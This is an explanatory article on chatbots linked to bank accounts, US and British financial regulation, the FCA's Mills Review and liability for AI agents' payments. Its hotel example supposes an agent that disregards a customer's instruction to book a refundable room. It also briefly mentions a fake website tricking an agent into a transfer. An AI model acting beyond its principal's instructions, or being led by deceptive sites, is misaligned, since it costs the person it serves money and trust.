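European regulators have argued mostly about personal data that developers took from the web without asking. In 2026 chatbots also began using financial data that people share deliberately. On 15 May OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect ChatGPT to their bank accounts, a day after Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a similar feature. ChatGPT can only read the accounts, but other companies already let customers use AI agents to trade and spend.

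### From the bank to the answer

Suppose a woman wants to know how quickly she could pay off her credit card. She opens the finance page in ChatGPT, signs in to her bank through the data aggregator Plaid and chooses which accounts to share. Plaid sends OpenAI her balances, transactions, investments and debts. OpenAI's software sorts her spending into categories, usually within minutes. When she asks about the card, the model can use these records to write a plan based on what she earns and spends.

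ChatGPT's personal finance feature works with more than 12,000 financial institutions, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers, move money or change an account. The feature was at first limited to Pro subscribers. OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus subscription on 25 June, and by mid-November Americans could use it for free. They could also connect their Experian credit report, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*. One company can therefore hold a person's spending, investments and credit history, along with everything else they have told the chatbot.

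If she disconnects her bank, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, and Plaid deletes the data it holds for that connection. But her past conversations and her "financial memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about her goals and obligations, remain until she deletes them separately. If an answer in June included her salary, the figure will still be in that conversation after she disconnects in July.

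Conversations about her accounts follow the same training setting as her other chats. OpenAI may train later models on an answer that lists her debts unless she has switched training off. OpenAI does not make clear whether it also trains on synced records that never appear in a conversation. Deleting the records would not remove anything a model had already learned from them.

More than 200 million people a month asked ChatGPT about money before the launch, according to OpenAI. With connected accounts, the answers should at least fit their circumstances better. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to test the feature. Its default model scored 79 out of 100 on the test, which OpenAI designed and which does not measure how often a mistake would cost a customer money.

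OpenAI also plans to work with the software company Intuit to let users get a credit card recommendation, see their chance of approval and apply, all inside ChatGPT. If card issuers pay for these referrals, OpenAI will have a reason to recommend the cards whose issuers pay the most.

### Which American laws apply

The customer's right to share her bank data comes from section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The CFPB cannot enforce its rule under that section, so private contracts govern most of the connections. The rule would have limited OpenAI to using her data as reasonably necessary to provide or improve the service she requested. OpenAI would have found it hard to justify training a general-purpose model on her transactions.

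The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to keep customers' data secure and to let customers opt out of some sharing with outside companies. It covers many companies that are not banks, including those that process financial data, so it probably covers Plaid. Whether it covers OpenAI is less certain. OpenAI could argue that finance is a small part of what it does, and a regulator could reply that a product with its own finance page and bank connections is a financial service.

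Even if the Act applies, it mostly restricts sharing data with other companies and does little to limit a company's own use of the data. If it doesn't apply, the FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against the photo company Everalbum.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the Experian connection. Experian can supply the report because the customer has given permission, and OpenAI may use it only for the purposes she approved. If OpenAI started selling lenders information about which users were likely to repay, it might itself count as a credit bureau under the Act.

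ChatGPT's answers could also fall under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which generally requires a company to register if it is in the business of advising people about securities for compensation. The Act does not cover help with a budget or a credit card, because neither is a security, but it could cover advice to sell a particular fund. A subscription fee might count as compensation.

The Investment Advisers Act exempts publishers, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied this exemption to newsletters that gave every reader the same impersonal advice. An answer based on one user's portfolio is much more personal than a newsletter. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary or a registered investment adviser, but a company's legal status depends on what it does, not on its disclaimer. Neither the SEC nor a court appears to have decided whether a company that provides such answers must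 register as an investment adviser.

### The Mills Review and its five levels

British regulators have examined these questions more thoroughly, although OpenAI's feature is not available in Britain. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. The Mills Review, published on 6 July as *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), drew on 140 written submissions, a survey and focus groups.

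Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels, named after the role left to the human.

| Level | Role of the human | What the AI might do about savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Explain the terms of an account |
| 2 | Collaborator | Compare accounts while the customer refines the search |
| 3 | Consultant | Build a plan for switching and ask for her preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Prepare a transfer for her to approve |
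| 5 | Observer | Move money within limits she set earlier, and keep a record |

ChatGPT's finance feature reaches roughly the third level, since it can recommend a plan but cannot prepare a transfer. Some American customers have given AI more control. Mills reports that the investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents, which can trade according to the customer's criteria. Robinhood's customers can also let an agent spend on a credit card.

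Mills then judges how well five parts of British regulation would work at each level. The table below condenses his ratings.

| Part of the rules | Works well | Becomes harder to apply | Comes under serious pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
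| Boundary between regulated advice and general guidance | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Regulatory perimeter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
| Operational resilience, which requires firms to plan for disruption | None | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |

Operational resilience becomes harder to maintain because many firms rely on the same few AI and cloud companies. A bank can prepare for a failure of its own systems, but an outage at a shared supplier could disrupt dozens of banks at once.

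The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty remain effective for longer because they apply to firms the FCA already oversees. Under the Senior Managers Regime, an executive remains accountable when software makes a decision, although at level 5 she may struggle to show that she took reasonable steps to control it. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm can ask a customer whether she understood one recommendation, but not whether she understood thousands of small transfers that an agent made over a year.

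These ratings are informed predictions. Few consumers in Britain use anything at level 5, so Mills could not test whether the rules fail there. The perimeter is the most urgent problem for consumers, because people already use chatbots at level 3.

### Why a chatbot's advice can fall outside the perimeter

In Britain, a company needs the FCA's permission to carry out certain activities "by way of business". These include recommending a particular investment to someone, but not explaining what a pension is or suggesting a monthly budget. A human adviser usually knows which of these she is doing, but a chatbot can move from a general explanation to a specific recommendation within one conversation.

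The FCA distinguishes general-purpose chatbots, which it says are not regulated, from tools set up specifically for finance. A chatbot company can argue that it sells software for answering all kinds of questions, that it never set out to advise on investments, and that users decide what to ask. On this view, it is not in the business of giving financial advice, even if some of its answers look like advice.

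In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) disagrees with the FCA. Fatchett, whose law firm specialises in financial services, asked several widely available chatbots for specific financial advice. He thinks the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny" but accepts that there are legal complications.

The legal definition of advice partly supports his argument. For most authorised firms, only a recommendation tailored to the customer counts as regulated investment advice. The definition is wider for a company without authorisation, where recommending a particular investment can be enough. A chatbot that uses someone's age, salary and savings to recommend a named fund may well meet either definition. It is uncertain whether the company behind it is giving that advice by way of business.

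This makes the market uneven, because a bank that gave the same answer would have to check that the fund suited the customer. Regulated firms therefore tend to be more cautious. The FCA has tried to help them with "targeted support", which lets firms make recommendations to groups of customers with common characteristics. But Mills points out that a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person.

Forcing chatbots to stop would also have a downside. Only about 9% of British adults get regulated financial advice in a year, and people keep about £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. A free answer that is usually right might help many of them. Consumer organisations told Mills that people had already made poor financial decisions because of inaccurate AI answers, but nobody seems to have counted how often this happens or how often the answers help.

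### What people expect if something goes wrong

Mills commissioned an online survey of 5,026 British adults with bank accounts, carried out in April 2026. Of those who managed any part of their finances, 16% used AI to help, mostly to explain or compare things. Of all respondents, 13% would give an AI tool real-time access to their financial data, compared with 36% of those who already used AI for their finances.

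People were less willing to use AI tools that had more control. The survey found that 36% would probably or definitely use a tool that made recommendations, 30% one that asked permission before each action, and 20% one that acted alone within set goals. The FCA equates the 20% to 11 million adults. That figure probably overstates future use, because people were responding to descriptions of products they had never used and did not have to hand over any money.

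More worryingly, only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to compensation if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad financial advice. The rest either didn't know or thought they had some protection. Similarly, the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% of the young investors surveyed wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

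In 2021, many of Britain's buy now, pay later customers made the same mistake by assuming they could complain to the ombudsman. A warning inside the chatbot might correct the belief, but it would not compensate anyone. When people were asked what would make them more willing to use AI, 32% chose clear protection if something went wrong, the most common answer.

### Seven recommendations and the FCA's response

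The first of Mills's seven recommendations is that the FCA should review the perimeter within three to six months. The review would examine how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or leave things as they are.

The other six recommendations are:

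- coordinate more closely with other regulators at home and abroad, and prepare a joint response to AI failures that affect many firms
- monitor how much control firms and consumers give to AI, and explain how existing rules apply
- expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess AI models independently
- lead work on common standards for identifying AI agents, recording their authority and deciding who is liable
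- use AI in the FCA's own supervision, with people still making the important decisions
- develop a trustworthy AI service, run in the public interest, to help people manage money

In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider asking for new powers. One possibility is direct use of the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury apply rules to a specific activity without requiring every company that does it to become fully authorised. For example, the government might require any chatbot that recommends investments to disclose referral payments, without treating its developer as a financial adviser.

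The perimeter review was due between early October 2026 and early January 2027. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* reports that the FCA had set itself this timetable, but the Mills Review only recommended the deadline. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that on 19 October the FCA urged AI companies to make the limits of their financial guidance clear, and that it was adding six of the Mills Review's recommendations to its existing work. By early December the FCA did not appear to have published a perimeter review or confirmed that one had begun.

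The FCA published guidance on AI agents on 24 November, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that some agents may need authorisation when they launch, while others may need it later as their developers add features. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for what happens when the firms use agents.

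Developers therefore have a clearer warning about agents than about chatbots that only give advice. A company that brought something like OpenAI's planned credit card service to Britain would probably need permission anyway, because introducing borrowers to lenders is already a regulated activity.

### An agent books the wrong room

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to book a refundable hotel room for no more than 300 pounds or dollars and lets it pay from his bank account. His bank has agreed to accept the agent's payments up to that limit. The agent books a non-refundable room for 280. He then falls ill and cannot travel.

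The customer probably authorised the payment under both British and American law. British law treats a payment as authorised if the customer consented to it in the way he had agreed with his bank. He had agreed to payments of up to 300, and the bank never saw his instruction that the room must be refundable. American law treats a payment as unauthorised if somebody other than the customer made it without his authority, but he gave the agent access to his account.

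Small changes to the story could change the result. The table assumes he reports the problem promptly. Courts have not yet settled most of these questions for AI agents.

| What happens | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books a non-refundable room for 280 | The customer bears the loss | The customer bears the loss |
| The agent spends 400, and the bank fails to apply the agreed limit | The bank probably has to refund him | Unclear, because he gave the agent access to his account |
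| A fake hotel website deceives the agent into making a bank transfer | Unclear, because the refund rules were written for people deceived by fraudsters | The customer probably bears the loss |
| A thief steals the agent's login and makes a payment | The bank refunds him, minus up to £35 | The bank refunds him, minus up to $50 |

The second row shows how badly the 1978 American law fits AI agents. A bank could compare the agent to a friend who borrows a customer's card and spends too much. The law usually makes the customer bear that loss. The customer could reply that the bank had agreed to a spending limit and was the only party able to enforce it.

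The man could next try to recover the 280 from the hotel, but the hotel supplied the room it had advertised. American federal law does not let him escape a contract merely because software made it for him. Britain's 14-day right to cancel many online purchases does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates.

His best claim is against the company that provided the agent, because the agent ignored his instruction. If he paid for the service, British consumer law requires the company to supply it with reasonable care, and the company cannot remove that duty in its terms. But he might have to go to court over £280, possibly against a company based abroad. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service would be free and easier to use, but it generally handles only complaints about regulated firms. In the United States, the company's terms may limit its liability or require private arbitration.

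If the agent had bought an investment instead of a hotel room, its provider might have needed the FCA's authorisation. British law often lets customers recover money they paid under agreements made by firms that should have been authorised but were not. To recover money this way, the customer would have to show that the provider was carrying out a regulated activity, which is also hard to establish when a chatbot gives advice.

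Mills expects uncertainty about liability to hold back the technology. A bank that doesn't know who will pay for an agent's mistake will sensibly ask the customer to confirm every payment, which keeps the agent at level 4. Card networks and technology companies are developing their own ways to identify agents, but these are incompatible. He would prefer common standards that let any firm check who authorised an agent, what it is allowed to do and whether the customer has withdrawn permission.

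Such a standard would have helped in the hotel example only if it covered the type of room as well as the price. The hotel's system could then have rejected the booking, or a court could have seen which instruction the agent had not followed.

Agents already make payments on a large scale in China. Mills reports that Alipay, a Chinese payment company, handled 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026.

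### Clarify the old rules or write new ones

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what AI would do. According to Mondaq's *FCA launches review about how AI will reshape retail financial services*, the committee thought the FCA and other public institutions were not doing enough to manage the risks. Linklaters' *UK FCA opens review into long term impact of AI* notes that the committee also asked the FCA for more guidance on how its rules apply to AI.

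Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a conference in June 2026 that "technology is moving much faster than many regulatory paradigms," according to PYMNTS. But in October Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not be advocating legislative change, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The FCA is therefore unlikely to ask soon for the new powers in the Mills Review.

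Firms mostly agree with the FCA. Those that responded to Mills wanted to keep the current system and asked how to apply it, and none argued for changing senior managers' accountability. A duty to deliver good outcomes can apply to any technology, whereas detailed rules for today's models might soon be out of date. Firms also have a commercial reason to prefer clarification, since they have already paid to comply with the existing rules.

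But regulated firms would like their competitors to face similar rules. PIMFA, a trade association for wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed the proposal to reconsider the regulatory perimeter and stressed the need for a level playing field, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. The consumer group Which? says tools designed to serve consumers could make searching easier and find products that suit them better, but it also warns of misleading information and personalisation that exploits people.

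Clarifying existing rules is a reasonable approach for banks and other authorised firms. It does much less about a chatbot company outside the regulatory perimeter, because the Consumer Duty does not apply to that company. Before it could apply the Duty, the FCA would have to decide that the company's existing activities need authorisation, or persuade the Treasury to change the law.

International bodies are unlikely to settle the matter soon. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Mills found that such bodies were not yet trying to write comprehensive standards. Guidance for financial institutions would also not cover a general-purpose assistant whose developer is not a financial institution.

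### The four dates so far

| Date | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2026, with bank connections in Perplexity and ChatGPT | No launch of ChatGPT's bank connections yet |
| Mass use | No published count of people with connected accounts | By April 2026 for AI help with personal finances, with about 8 million adults, mostly without connected accounts |
| First formal act by a regulator | None apparent by early December 2026 | January 2026, when the FCA asked for evidence for the Mills Review |
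| Binding rules in force | None written for the product | None written for the product |

The British figure is an estimate based on Mills's survey. OpenAI's figure of 200 million monthly users with questions about money is not enough to determine the American date, because it is worldwide and most of those users may never have connected an account. Now that free users can connect their accounts, the number of people who have done so could quickly reach the millions.

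British officials began studying AI agents unusually early, before any of the largest chatbot companies had offered British customers a direct bank connection. Kenya's central bank similarly studied M-Pesa before its launch. But Safaricom, M-Pesa's operator, wanted approval, while a chatbot company that believes its service falls outside the FCA's remit has no similar reason to ask for it.
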